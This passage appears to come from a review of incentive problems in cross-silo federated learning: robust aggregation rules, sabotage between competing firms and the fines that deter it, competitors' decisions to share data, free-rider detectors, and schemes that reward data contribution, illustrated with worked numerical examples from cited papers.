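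There is also evidence that false updates are more dangerous than poisoned data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) compares how much each threat weakens the guarantee that a model will work on new data. If f of n contributors are dishonest, poisoned data weakens the guarantee in proportion to f/(n − f), which stays below 1 as long as they are a minority. Arbitrary false updates weaken it at least in proportion to √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third or more are dishonest, and this grows without limit as the dishonest share approaches half. Verifying computations may therefore still be worthwhile, since it prevents false updates.

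### Limiting each contributor's pull

The server can use an aggregation rule that limits the effect of long updates instead of charging for them. The simplest such rule is the median. If three contributors prefer 0, 1 and 5, the median is 1, and the first can't lower it by claiming to prefer −100. With one parameter and an odd number of contributors, reporting its true preference is always a contributor's best choice.

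With an even number of contributors, the server might take the midpoint of the two middle gradients. In the four-contributor example, the model then settles at 0.75. The first contributor no longer gains by tripling its gradient, because that gradient was already the largest. But the third contributor's loss is now 6.69 and the average loss is 2.84, both higher than when the server averaged the gradients and the first contributor tripled its own. The first contributor's loss is 0.56, so it does better by being honest under the median than it did by tripling under the average. The second contributor still has an incentive to cheat, because tripling its gradient moves the model to 0.875, closer to the value of 1 that it prefers.

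One way to extend the median to real models, which have many parameters, is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the submitted vectors. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tug of war in which everyone pulls with the same force, however far away they stand. A single contributor can move an average anywhere, but no minority can do that to the geometric median.

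In an experiment by Farhadkhani and colleagues, one dishonest contributor faced ten honest ones, each with 6,000 images of digits, and tried to make the shared model get every digit wrong. The dishonest contributor succeeded when the penalty was the squared distance between personal and shared models, which makes the shared model behave like an average. It failed when the penalty was the plain distance, as in the geometric median.

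Even with the geometric median, a contributor can gain by misreporting its position. It can't pull harder, but it can change the direction of its pull. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one of three contributors gets about 13% closer to its target this way. They also proved that this gain has no general upper limit, although the largest gains require very particular positions. The gain is limited when there are many contributors whose preferences are drawn independently from a smooth distribution, but a consortium of five can't rely on that limit.

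El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn of a vicious cycle. A contributor's most effective false submission tends to be closer than its true preference to the dimension on which the others already disagree most. If every contributor misreports this way, the submissions line up along that dimension, and the other dimensions stop affecting the vote. For example, banks that disagree mainly about how many honest payments to block might lose any say over which kinds of fraud the model looks for.

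### Unusual data and the cost of robustness

Robust rules reduce the effect of updates that differ from the rest, including those from honest contributors with unusual data. *ProDiGy* notes that strong heterogeneity can resemble an attack even when everyone is honest, and that robust rules work best when honest gradients are similar. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that centred clipping, which shortens updates far from a reference point, can be biased when there are outliers and can fail when the data are very heterogeneous and there are many outliers. It proposes a rule that reduces this bias.

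No rule can entirely stop dishonest contributors from pushing the shared model away from the average of what the honest ones want. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that if F of N contributors are dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee to keep the model's distance from that average below F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement among the honest contributors. With one dishonest contributor out of four, this limit is a third of the largest disagreement. If half or more are dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee any such limit.

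They also object to discarding outliers on ethical grounds. Where people disagree about what the model should do, as with hate speech, throwing out unusual data can mean ignoring a minority's views. The objection is weaker if the outlier comes from a faulty scanner, but whoever runs the server may not know which case applies.

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured who loses out, using medical data divided as they were between real institutions. Four hospitals supplied data on heart disease, six regions on breast cancer and six centres on skin lesions. When every institution had an equal vote, robust rules consistently discounted whichever one sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data this was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the patients. In the other two datasets, larger institutions tended to lose influence. An institution therefore can't tell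 from its size whether it will lose out.

Some well-known defences don't work with so few contributors. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five contributors to withstand one attacker, and Bulyan, a related rule, needs seven.

Giving larger institutions more weight creates another problem. One skin centre had 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median always equals the value from a contributor with more than half the weight, so the other five centres had no effect on the model, even when nobody was attacking it.

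Malkani also tested what happens when that centre sends false updates, and trained a model without the centre to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of losing its honest data. Under robust rules with equal votes, losing the honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and the attack lowered it by only 2.3 to 3.8 points. Under the rules that relied on size weights, the attack lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points.

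## Sabotage between competitors, and penalties that deter it

A competitor may want to damage its rivals' models as well as steer the shared one. Dorner and colleagues studied sabotage in a game where N firms all want to estimate the same quantity, which could be the average loss from a fraudulent payment. Each firm's reward is its rivals' average squared error minus λ times its own. The game has one round:

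1. Each firm averages its own data. We can set the expected squared error of this estimate to 1.
2. It sends the estimate to the server, possibly after adding random noise or shifting it.
3. The server averages the N messages and returns the result.
4. Each firm removes its own distortion from the result.
5. It mixes the corrected result with its own estimate, giving its own estimate an extra weight β between 0 and 1. A more cautious firm chooses a higher β.

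If everyone is honest, the best β is 0 and each firm's error is 1/N. Adding a moderate amount of noise has the same effect as hiding data. For example, if all the firms' data come from one distribution, a firm that adds noise as large as its own sampling error effectively hides half of its records.

### Why the distortion has no limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which every firm's distortion is finite. The argument for noise goes as follows:

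1. If one firm adds noise with variance α², the server's result becomes worse by α²/N² for every rival. The firm's own error doesn't change, because it subtracts the noise.
2. Rivals can defend themselves by raising β. But as long as the noise is finite, the server's result still tells them something, so their best β is always below 1.
3. Every rival therefore gives the server's result some weight, and the firm can always hurt them more by adding more noise.
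4. Whatever finite amount of noise a firm has chosen, it would do better with a larger amount, so the firms never settle.

If one of three firms adds noise with a variance of 9, its rivals' best response is to set β to 0.6, and their error rises from 0.33 to 0.73. If the variance is 81, their error is 0.95, barely better than the 1 they would get by working alone. The noisy firm's error stays at 0.33 if its rivals are honest, but they have the same incentive to add noise.

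This collapse requires that firms can send any message, however absurd. Dorner and colleagues also solved a version where noise is capped and shifts aren't allowed. Every firm then adds as much noise as the cap allows, and each has an error of (1 + v)/(N + v), where v is the largest permitted variance. With v = 1, the error is 0.5 for three firms and 0.18 for ten, compared with 0.33 and 0.10 under honesty. So if the server rejected implausible messages, joint training would still be worthwhile, although the firms would lose some of the benefit.

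### Charging firms for being far from the average

To remove the incentive altogether, Dorner and colleagues charge each firm C‖mᵢ − m̄‖², where mᵢ is its message, m̄ is the average message and C is a price. The server divides each firm's penalty equally among the others, so firm i's net bill is

C(‖mᵢ − m̄‖² − the mean of ‖mⱼ − m̄‖² over the other firms)

This rule penalizes an update for its distance from everyone else's, rather than for its length as the rule of Chakarov and colleagues does. It therefore penalizes even an update of normal length if it points in an unusual direction.

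We can work out how high the price has to be by following noise with variance α² through the formula:

1. The noise raises the rivals' average error by at most α²/N², which is what the firm gains.
2. It raises the firm's own penalty by C(N − 1)²α²/N².
3. It also moves the average message, which raises each rival's penalty by Cα²/N². The firm gets this amount back through the redistribution.
4. The net charge exceeds the gain if C((N − 1)² − 1) > 1, or C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1).

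The minimum price is 1/3 for three firms and 1/80 for ten. It falls quickly because, with more firms, each has less power over the average and its message stands out more. The formula has no solution for two firms, because both messages are always equally far from their average and the penalties cancel out. A consortium of two would have to pay the penalties to someone else, and then even honest firms would lose money.

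Above the minimum price, honesty is an equilibrium in which every firm's expected bill is zero. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest equilibria also exist, but they expect firms to find these hard to coordinate on, since no particular lie is as obvious a choice as honesty.

A firm also has to want to join. Joining improves its own estimate but also gives its rivals one more source of data. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the others take part honestly, a firm gains by joining whenever λ > N/(N − 1)², which is 0.75 for three firms and about 0.12 for ten. Their proof drops a positive term, and keeping it gives a weaker condition, λ > 1/(N − 1)², which is 0.25 for three firms and about 0.01 for ten. For example, a firm with λ = 0.5 has a reward of 0.17 if it joins two others and 0 if it stays out. Even a firm that cares much more about hurting its rivals than about its own accuracy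 may therefore have reason to join, especially if the consortium is large.

The penalty is based on peer prediction, which pays online raters according to how well their ratings predict other people's. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to contributors that might skip the work and send random updates. It compares contributors with one another, using either their predictions on a public test set or the signs of their updates. It assumes that a contributor cares only about its payment and the cost of its effort. Payments just large enough to cover the cost of honest work might not deter sabotage by a firm that also profits from its rivals' errors.

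### Returning noisier estimates to suspicious firms

Fines work only if the firms agree on payments and someone collects them. Dorner and colleagues therefore designed a version without money, in which the server adds noise to the estimate it returns to each firm. The noise has an expected squared size of C‖mᵢ − m̄‖², so the further a firm's message is from the average, the worse its estimate. This works like a fine because the firm loses λ for each unit of error in its own estimate. For λ = 1, the minimum C is the same as with fines.

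Unlike the fines, this noise is pure waste, since nobody receives what a penalised firm loses. Honest firms get noisy estimates too, because their messages also differ from the average by chance. At the minimum penalty, each firm's error rises from 0.33 to 0.5 with three honest firms, and from 0.100 to 0.111 with ten.

The original theorem for this version was wrong. Dorner and colleagues found the mistake while trying to use a large language model to formalise the paper in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem left out firms that ignore the server's result. A firm that sets β to 1 uses only its own data, so noise added by the server doesn't affect it. It can then send messages with unlimited noise and make its rivals' errors as large as it likes, while its own error stays at 1. The version with fines doesn't have this problem, because a firm has to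 pay its fine even if it ignores the server's result.

The corrected theorem assumes that β stays below a limit:

β < 1 − 1/√(Cλ(N − 1)²(1 + C))

Raising the penalty moves this limit closer to 1, so the server can deter any firm that is committed to using the shared result at least a little. But it also adds noise for honest firms. Suppose λ = 1 and the server wants to deter every firm that gives the shared result at least a fifth of the weight. With three firms, the penalty has to be set at about 2.05, which leaves each honest firm with an error of 0.78. With ten, the penalty is about 0.25 and the error is 0.28. Both errors are lower than a firm would have working alone, but three firms lose two-thirds of the benefit of working together. The moneyless version therefore suits large groups whose members need the model, and it can't stop a participant that joined only to do damage.

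### Experiments on handwriting and tweets

Dorner and colleagues tested the fines on neural networks, which the theory doesn't cover, using the FeMNIST and Twitter tasks that Chakarov and colleagues also used. In each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen participants each sent a gradient based on 90% of their data, and the other 10% served as test data. A third of the participants added random noise to their gradients. Their reward was the shared model's final loss minus their net payments. This is a harsh test, because a worse model increased their reward.

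| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone is honest | 86% | 68% |
| Noise level | 9 | 5 |
| Resulting increase in loss | 0.042 | 0.079 |
| Highest price tested | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| What 90% of honest participants paid less than, at that price | 0.006 | 0.034 |

Without fines, contributors benefited from adding noise on both datasets. With a high enough price, their best choice was to add almost none. On FeMNIST, a price of 0.00005 was enough to deter noise at level 9. Payments are proportional to the price, so at that price nine in ten honest writers would have paid less than about 0.0015. The fines were more burdensome on Twitter, where the corresponding limit of 0.034 is over 40% of the damage the noise did.

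Replacing the average with a median reduced the damage from a given amount of noise, but participants could do as much harm as before by adding more. Fines still deterred them. A robust rule alone may therefore start an arms race with a strategic competitor, while a fine makes escalation expensive.

On FeMNIST, training regularly broke down in at least one of the ten runs when the noise level was above 6, so the loss reported at level 9 may understate the damage. The experiment also had 3,597 writers, who each took part about nine times on average. In a consortium of five banks, each bank would take part in every round, and a bank with unusual customers would be penalized each time.

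### Outliers, collusion and the size of the fine

The theory assumes that every firm is estimating the same thing and doesn't know whether its own data are unusual. Honest firms then pay nothing on average because good and bad luck cancel out. Suppose instead that three honest firms have estimates of 0, 0 and 3. The average is 1, so the squared distances from it are 1, 1 and 4. The third firm pays 3C, and the other two receive 1.5C each. Even at the minimum price, C = 1/3, the third firm pays 1, which is more than the 0.67 by which it expected joint training to reduce its error.

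If the third firm knows in advance that its customers are different, it may stay out, and the model then loses the data it most needs to work for those customers. Dorner and colleagues raise this objection themselves and recommend keeping the price as low as possible and using the scheme only among firms with similar data. They also cite a proof that peer prediction rewards people for reporting what everyone knows rather than what is true, which is a particular problem for a firm that knows something the others don't. If the firms want different models, they also have an incentive to steer the model, which this game does not include.

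Collusion can make sabotage profitable even above the minimum price. Dorner and colleagues expect their scheme to withstand small coalitions but haven't proved it. Suppose two of ten firms shift their messages by the same amount, d, and tell each other so that both can correct for it. Each honest firm's error rises by 0.04d², four times as much as when one firm acts alone. But at a price of C, each colluder's net charge is 0.53Cd², compared with 0.8Cd² for a lone saboteur, because the other colluder has helped to move the average towards its message. The pair profits unless the price is above about 1/15, more than five times the minimum of 1/80. With five colluders, the charges cancel out, so no price deters them, and with six, the honest firms pay the colluders.

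The theorem measures market gains and fines in units of squared error, and assumes that a unit is worth the same to every firm. If a rise of 1 in its rivals' error earns a firm €3 million, a consortium of three has to set the price C above €1 million. As with the rule of Chakarov and colleagues, setting C requires knowing what firms stand to gain, and setting it too high makes honest outliers pay larger fines.

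With many rounds of training, the guarantees cover fewer kinds of sabotage. Dorner and colleagues proved that high enough fines keep each firm's noise below a chosen limit ε, whatever the others do. The price in each round must be proportional to N/(ε(N − 2)). But the theorem assumes bowl-shaped losses, fresh data in every round, and firms that decide how much noise to add before training starts. A real saboteur could watch training and save its noise for the most damaging moment. It could also push the model in a chosen direction, which the single-round theorem covers but this one doesn't. Dorner and colleagues argue that the server could cancel a fixed push, though it would have to anticipate the direction.

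### When competitors share at all

Economic models of how customers choose between firms make it possible to ask whether rivals would join in the first place.

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) considers firms that use machine learning to cut their costs, such as taxi companies that train models to schedule their drivers. More data lowers a firm's costs, but with diminishing returns. γ measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Two firms share all their data only if both expect higher profits.

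The firm with less data always gains from sharing. The larger one gains only if its rival has enough data to offer. If the avoidable part of a firm's costs is inversely proportional to the amount of data, their formulas give the following limits on how many times as much data the larger firm can have before it refuses:

| Similarity of products (γ) | Firms choose how much to sell | Firms choose prices |
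|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 1.15 |

Price competition is fiercer, so its limits are lower. Limits are higher for harder learning tasks, where extra data remain useful for longer. If costs instead fall with the square root of the amount of data, the limit of 2.00 rises to about 2.25.

Allowing firms to share only part of their data doesn't help much when one has far more data than the other. Tsoy and Konstantinov modelled a negotiation in which both firms try to do better than they would without sharing. The smaller firm shares all its data. If the larger one has ten times as much data and γ is 0.5, it shares about 0.2% of its own. In simulations with three and four firms, firms also formed smaller sharing groups when their products were more similar.

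These results suggest that many of the firms with the strongest motive for sabotage would never join. If two banks offer nearly identical accounts, each gains a lot from the other's errors, but the bank with more data probably won't share it. The firms that do join would then tend to have a high λ. This fits what Kuo and colleagues heard about partnerships forming between organisations of similar size, though the model doesn't include the legal and practical reasons for such partnerships.

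Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, reach a similar conclusion for two firms that use a shared model to improve their products. The firms set prices, and customers choose how much to buy from each. Let f(D) be the improvement in quality from an amount of data D, and suppose the first firm has more data than the second. The first gains from joint training only if

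(f(D₁ + D₂) − f(D₂)) / (f(D₁ + D₂) − f(D₁)) < (2 − γ²)/γ

The left side compares how much the two firms' products improve. If f is a square root and the first firm has ten times as much data as its rival, the rival's product improves 15 times as much as the first firm's. The first firm then joins only if γ is below about 0.13. If it has three times as much data, it joins if γ is below about 0.48.

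The firm with less data could pay the other to join, but this works only when competition is moderate. In one of the cases that Meng and colleagues simulated, the firms have 30 and 10 units of data and initial qualities of 20 and 15. By their formulas, a subsidy can get both firms to join when γ is between about 0.48 and 0.78. Below that range, the larger firm joins without being paid, and above it, the larger firm loses more than the smaller one gains.

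Meng and colleagues also found that firms that join contribute all their data, even though this helps their rival. Dorner and colleagues found that competitors are better off hiding data. The results differ because a firm in Meng and colleagues' newer model can't use the data it withholds, so withholding harms its own product as well as its rival's, and the harm to its own matters more. In Dorner and colleagues' game, a firm avoids that harm by correcting its copy privately. Real firms usually keep their data and can train further on them, so the optimistic result probably applies only if something prevents them from using a better private version.

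### Who gains market share

Joint training can raise a firm's profit while reducing its market share. In the same example from Meng and colleagues, with γ at 0.4, the firm with more data makes 63% of sales when it trains alone and 58% with joint training. But total sales grow, and its profit rises by 1.5%, while its rival's rises by 53%. Meng and colleagues proved that customers also benefit whenever both firms want to join, because the improvement in quality outweighs the higher prices. The larger firm might still refuse if it worries about what a stronger rival will do later, which a model with a single round of sales doesn't capture.

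In *MarS-FL*, Wu and Yu call a market δ-stable if no firm loses more than δ in market share by joining the training. They assume that some customers stay loyal, some leave the market and some reconsider. Those who reconsider, and any new customers, divide among the firms in proportion to how much each firm's model has improved.

Suppose two banks have 70% and 30% of a market. At each bank, 80% of customers are loyal, 2% leave the market and 18% reconsider, while new customers add 10% to the market. If both models improve equally, the larger bank's share falls from 70% to 64.8%. To lose no more than two percentage points, it needs at least 62% of the total improvement. But the bank with more data usually starts with a better model and has less room to improve, so it is unlikely to get that much of the improvement if both banks receive the same final model.

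Wu and Yu found that joint training was viable in all the markets they simulated, but this result follows from their assumption that all the firms have equally loyal customers. Under that assumption, their formula always allows a division of the improvements that keeps the market stable, namely one in proportion to existing market shares. This doesn't establish that any training method can produce that division. They also concluded that each firm's best strategy is to contribute all of its data, whatever the others do. But their proof leaves out the reason a competitor would hesitate, because it assumes that a firm's extra data don't improve its rivals' models.

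Another weakness of *MarS-FL* is that its customers respond to how much a model has improved rather than how good it is. If two banks end up with the same model, customers prefer the bank whose model used to be worse. Tsoy and Konstantinov object that the framework doesn't explain how better models affect the market, so it can be used to judge a coalition only after the fact.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues' contract gives firms different amounts of data so that their relative market shares stay fixed. This avoids the larger firm's loss and raises every firm's profit by the same percentage. They tested it on 20,000 hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, divided among two to ten imaginary firms that each had to predict which type of hotel a customer would book. Profits rose by 8% to 68%. The gains were smallest for two very unequal firms with an easy prediction task, and largest for many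 similar firms with a hard one.

The contract was also hard to exploit by hiding data. A single firm that understated how much data it had could raise its profit by at most 0.04%. When two firms both did so, the largest gain was 1.4%. However, the firms in the test drew their bookings at random from the same source, and a firm with unusual customers might gain more by hiding their data. The test also didn't include false data.

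Recent work also lets competitors choose how much to contribute. In Nguyen and colleagues' framework, each organisation decides how much artificial training data to generate in each round. They proved that this is a weighted potential game, meaning that when one organisation changes its strategy, its gain or loss is proportional to the change in a single function shared by all. *Contribution-based Federated Learning in Cybersecurity* (Sharma, Agrawal and Singh, 2026) models competing firms that train a cyberattack detector together. A firm's protection depends on how many others take part and on the quality of its own contribution, so it has a reason to contribute well even though its competitors benefit.

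## Free riders: detection, and rewards for contributing

A free rider takes the shared model while contributing little or nothing real. Unlike a saboteur, it wants the model to be good, so it tries to do no damage. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that has no data to offer but joins others in training a model for assessing loans, and sends false updates so that it receives the finished model.

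The simplest way for a free rider to hide is to return the model it has just received with a little random noise added. A better way is to subtract the previous shared model from the current one and send the difference as its update. This looks plausible because it is the average of what everyone sent in the round before. Neither method changes where the model settles, since the model keeps moving until the honest updates cancel out. This kind of free rider gets a full reward for no contribution, but it has almost no influence on the model.

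A free rider can also train properly on a tiny dataset, such as 100 records copied until they look like 10,000. Its updates do influence the model, and if the server weights contributors by dataset size, each of the 100 original records counts as much as 100 of anyone else's.

Other free riders contribute honestly at first and then stop. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, calls them dynamic free riders and suggests that a firm might stop because its computing budget, its priorities or its relationship with a competitor changes. They are harder to catch because they have real data and a record of honest work.

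### Watching how weights change

Chen and colleagues noticed that a free rider can imitate the result of training more easily than the process. Their detector works as follows:

1. After each step of local training, a contributor calculates the average change in the weights of the model's second-to-last layer.
2. It adds one to a count for every weight that changed by more than this average.
3. After e steps, every weight has a count between 0 and e. The contributor sends the counts to the server along with its update.
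4. The server compares everyone's counts and flags the contributors whose counts differ most from the rest.

In honest training, the number of steps that change a weight varies from weight to weight, because different batches of data move different weights. A free rider that makes up its update all at once has no steps to count. If it pretends to have made the update in e equal steps, every weight's count is either 0 or e. The server then averages the flagged and unflagged contributors separately, so suspected free riders receive a model that contains none of the honest contributors' work.

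This detector adds up the counts from all rounds, so an honest start can hide later free riding. Nakamura had 30% of contributors stop training after two honest rounds. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the detector often failed to detect them by the end of training. Judging each round separately helped against most disguises but often not against replays. Nakamura also devised a disguise that is harder to detect, in which the free rider divides the replayed change into e small steps, adds noise to each, and counts as it goes.

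Nakamura's own detector, S2-WEF, relies on the server also having the past models. In each round, the server calculates the counts that a replay would produce and scores how closely each contributor's counts match them. A second score measures how much a contributor's counts differ from everyone else's. The server uses both scores to sort the contributors into two groups, if they separate clearly enough. It labels the more unusual group as free riders if at least half of its members exceed the threshold for either score.

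Nakamura tested S2-WEF on four datasets: handwritten digits, income records, and the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each test, one of ten contributors stopped training after two rounds and used one of five disguises. Each combination of dataset and disguise was tested with the data split evenly and unevenly, giving 40 settings, each run five times. The average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of free riders caught and is 1 at best, was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.861 in the other. On unevenly split CIFAR-10, the older detector caught none of the replays even when it judged each round separately, while S2-WEF had an F1 score of 0.984.

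The two scores detect different kinds of free riding. On the income records, the comparison between contributors missed every step-by-step replay, and the comparison with a simulated replay missed every free rider that added noise to the model it received. S2-WEF also worked when there were only five contributors, one of them a free rider, scoring 0.979 on CIFAR-10.

However, the contributors report the counts themselves. Nakamura acknowledges that a firm could train honestly for a while, learn what honest counts look like, and then fake them. The server could make this harder by changing which layer it requests counts for.

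### Scoring what an update contains

A free rider with a token dataset really does train, so its counts may look normal. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, look instead at how varied an update is. They take the update to the model's final layer, which has a separate set of weights for each class that the model can predict. From this they calculate p₁, p₂ and so on, the shares of the update that lie along different independent directions. The score is

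S = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Late in training, these directions roughly correspond to the classes. An update spread evenly over ten classes scores about 2.30, and one spread evenly over two classes scores about 0.69. The server doesn't need test data or any claim by the contributor about its dataset.

Ukaye and colleagues tested whether the score could identify free riders by training on CIFAR-10 with five contributors. One contributor had very little data, duplicated to match the others' dataset sizes. They ran five experiments and flagged contributors whose scores were far from the median. Detection was accurate in the middle and later parts of training but weaker in the first 50 rounds, when the method also flagged some honest contributors. They suggest this was because the scores had not yet separated. Weak early detection matters if a free rider can leave with a usable model before anyone notices.

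Both detectors require the server to see each contributor's update. A consortium that uses secure aggregation, as in Swift's design, would have to give up some of that privacy or find a way to calculate the scores on encrypted updates. Shapley values can also help filter out free riders, but calculating them usually requires a test set.

### False alarms

S2-WEF's lowest result came from a false alarm. In one of the five runs on unevenly split income records, an honest contributor's counts happened to resemble a replay. Nakamura attributes such errors to differences in the contributors' data, and notes that the small model used for this dataset also gave the detector less information.

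Even when nobody was free riding, S2-WEF wrongly flagged contributors 8.8% of the time on the income records and 9.7% of the time on CIFAR-10. With ten contributors, that is nearly one per round. This is probably partly because the threshold for differing from the others is always slightly below the highest score in the round, so the most unusual contributor exceeds it even if everyone is honest. That contributor is then flagged unless the sorting into groups prevents it.

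S2-WEF leaves flagged updates out of the average but still sends everyone the same model. A free rider loses nothing when the server catches it, but an honest contributor flagged by mistake loses all its influence in that round. Nakamura recognises that this may be unfair and leaves incentive design for later work. The detector changed the shared model's overall accuracy by at most 1.09 percentage points, but the loss could be larger for an excluded contributor's customers.

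A consortium could use flags as evidence of a breach of contract. The contracts that Kuo and colleagues heard about cover the training procedure, the data each party should provide and the penalties for violations, but the other parties can't tell from a contract whether someone did the training. At a false-alarm rate of 8.8%, an honest contributor would receive four or five flags on average in a project of 50 rounds, so a single flag is weak evidence. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, although an honest contributor with unusual data might also receive them.

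The entropy score has a similar problem with specialists. Ukaye and colleagues showed that contributors with equal amounts of data but fewer classes get lower scores. They argue that entropy is still fairer than measuring how similar an update is to the average, because an unusual update can earn credit if it is varied. That doesn't help a hospital that treats only one rare disease. Its updates are both unusual and narrow, and could resemble those of a free rider with a token dataset.

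Ukaye and colleagues judged the scores by how well they tracked the accuracy each contributor achieved when training alone. The correlation was as high as 0.97 on artificially divided photographs, but only 0.35 to 0.40 on handwriting divided by writer. That accuracy is also an imperfect measure of contribution, because the specialist hospital would do badly on a general test but might be the only source of data on its disease. One version of the method weights the average by the entropy scores, so the hospital would also lose influence.

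### Tying accuracy to data

The alternative to catching free riders is to make free riding unattractive. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) models a contributor that pays a cost c for each data point and wants to maximise a(m) − cm, where a(m) is the accuracy of a model trained on m points. Each extra point improves the model less than the one before, so a contributor working alone stops after collecting s points, when the next point would cost more than the accuracy it adds.

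If everyone receives the same model regardless of what they contribute, the participant with the lowest cost of collecting data collects as much as it would alone. The others collect nothing, because the model they receive is already good enough that more data wouldn't be worth the cost to them. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free riding, because joint training then uses no more data than one participant would have collected anyway. In a competitive market, the prospect of subsidising rivals this way can also keep a consortium from forming.

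Their remedy, accuracy shaping, gives each contributor a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it supplies:

| Data supplied by contributor i | Accuracy of the model it receives |
|---|---|
| Up to sᵢ | a(mᵢ) |
| Between sᵢ and tᵢ | a(sᵢ) + (cᵢ + ε)(mᵢ − sᵢ) |
| tᵢ or more | a(Σⱼ mⱼ) |

A contributor that supplies up to sᵢ data points receives a model only as accurate as one it could have trained alone. Beyond sᵢ, each additional point adds slightly more accuracy than it costs to supply, by a small margin ε. At tᵢ points, the contributor's model is as accurate as the one trained on everyone's data. The server can produce the weaker models by training on part of the data or by adding noise.

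Suppose four firms each have a cost of 1/8,000 per data point, except that one firm's cost is very slightly lower, and a model trained on m points has accuracy 0.95 − 2/√m. Working alone, each firm collects 400 points.

| Arrangement | Points per firm | Accuracy | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 400 | 85.0% | 0.80 |
| Everyone gets the same model | 400 from one firm, 0 from the rest | 85.0% | 0.80 for one firm, 0.85 for the rest |
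| Accuracy shaping | 939 | 91.7% | 0.80 |
| Each supplies what it would collect alone | 400 | 90.0% | 0.85 |

Accuracy shaping collects more than nine times as much data as giving everyone the same model. All four firms get the full model, so the server never has to carry out its threat. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, when costs are known, no scheme that firms would willingly join can collect more data.

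The firms gain nothing, because the cost of collecting the extra data cancels out the benefit of the better model. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the whole surplus goes to the people who use the firms' products. That may suit a government that wants safer self-driving cars, as in their example, but it is a strange arrangement for competitors. If each firm supplied only 400 data points, all four would be better off than under accuracy shaping.

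The scheme also requires that the server have each firm's true costs. If one firm in the example claims eight times its true costs, the server calculates that the firm would collect only 100 points alone, and rewards each further point generously. If the others still supply 939 points each, the firm can supply about 264 and receive a model with 91.4% accuracy. Its accuracy minus its true cost rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Karimireddy and colleagues have a version for unknown costs, but the server has to give something up so that firms benefit from reporting honestly.

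*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness with fines and payments. Its scheme fines a firm for using more or less data than it would alone at the cost it reports, as in the last row of the table. To stop firms from lying about their costs, the scheme also charges each one a fee equal to its gain from joining, then redistributes the money through a contest in which a firm does best by reporting its true cost. The proof assumes that firms don't collude and know nothing about one another's costs. But banks in the same country probably have a good idea of their rivals' costs, because they hire similar staff to label similar transactions.

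Both schemes assume that all contributors draw their data from the same distribution. Accuracy shaping also treats every data point as equally valuable, and Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that it would need a way to verify data to deter fakes. Without one, a firm could copy 100 records until it had 939 and receive the full model. Prevention therefore doesn't remove the need for detectors, and a detector that mistakes unusual data for fake data would still penalise an honest firm.

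### Paying contributors for agreement

Contributors can also check one another through peer prediction, the idea behind Dorner and colleagues' penalty. In one form, correlated agreement, the server rewards contributors whose reports are related. A report might give the signs of a contributor's update, which show whether training moved each parameter up or down.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* simplifies the payment. The server picks a parameter and pays both members of a pair one unit if their signs for it match. It then compares one member's sign for a second parameter with the other's sign for a third, and subtracts one unit if those match. This prevents a contributor from earning money by always reporting a positive sign.

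Suppose up and down are equally common, and each contributor's training finds the right direction for 80% of parameters, with independent errors. Two honest contributors agree on the same parameter 68% of the time and on unrelated parameters 50% of the time, so each earns the difference, 0.18, on average. A contributor that sends random signs earns 0 on average, and one that reverses every sign averages −0.18 when paired with an honest contributor.

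Earlier versions reward any combination of reports that occurs more often than it would by chance. A contributor that reverses every sign remains perfectly predictable, so it can earn the full reward while damaging the model. The newer version rewards only exact matches, so it penalises reversal. It is called "knowledge-free" because it doesn't need to estimate how contributors' reports are related. When reports are signs, it requires each contributor's signs to be right more often than wrong.

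The payments were tested on updates from training language models for general questions, finance, medicine and code. Honest contributors earned about 0.21 to 0.45, those that sent zeros or random numbers earned about nothing, and those that reversed the signs of their updates earned −0.37 to −0.46. A contributor that sent one of its own old updates again still received part of the reward, though less for older updates. A free rider that stops midway can therefore still earn something. The test conditions were favourable, because the contributors had equal amounts of data from the same distribution.

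Collusion is a greater threat when the contributors are rivals. The proof covers colluders that all reverse or relabel honest reports, and shows that honest reporting earns a higher reward as long as the colluders are a minority. If every contributor relabels reports in the same way, nobody can detect it. The advantage of honest reporting may also disappear in a small consortium. With two colluders among five contributors, each honest contributor has two honest peers and two that reverse the signs of their reports, so its average reward is zero and it would earn no less by colluding.

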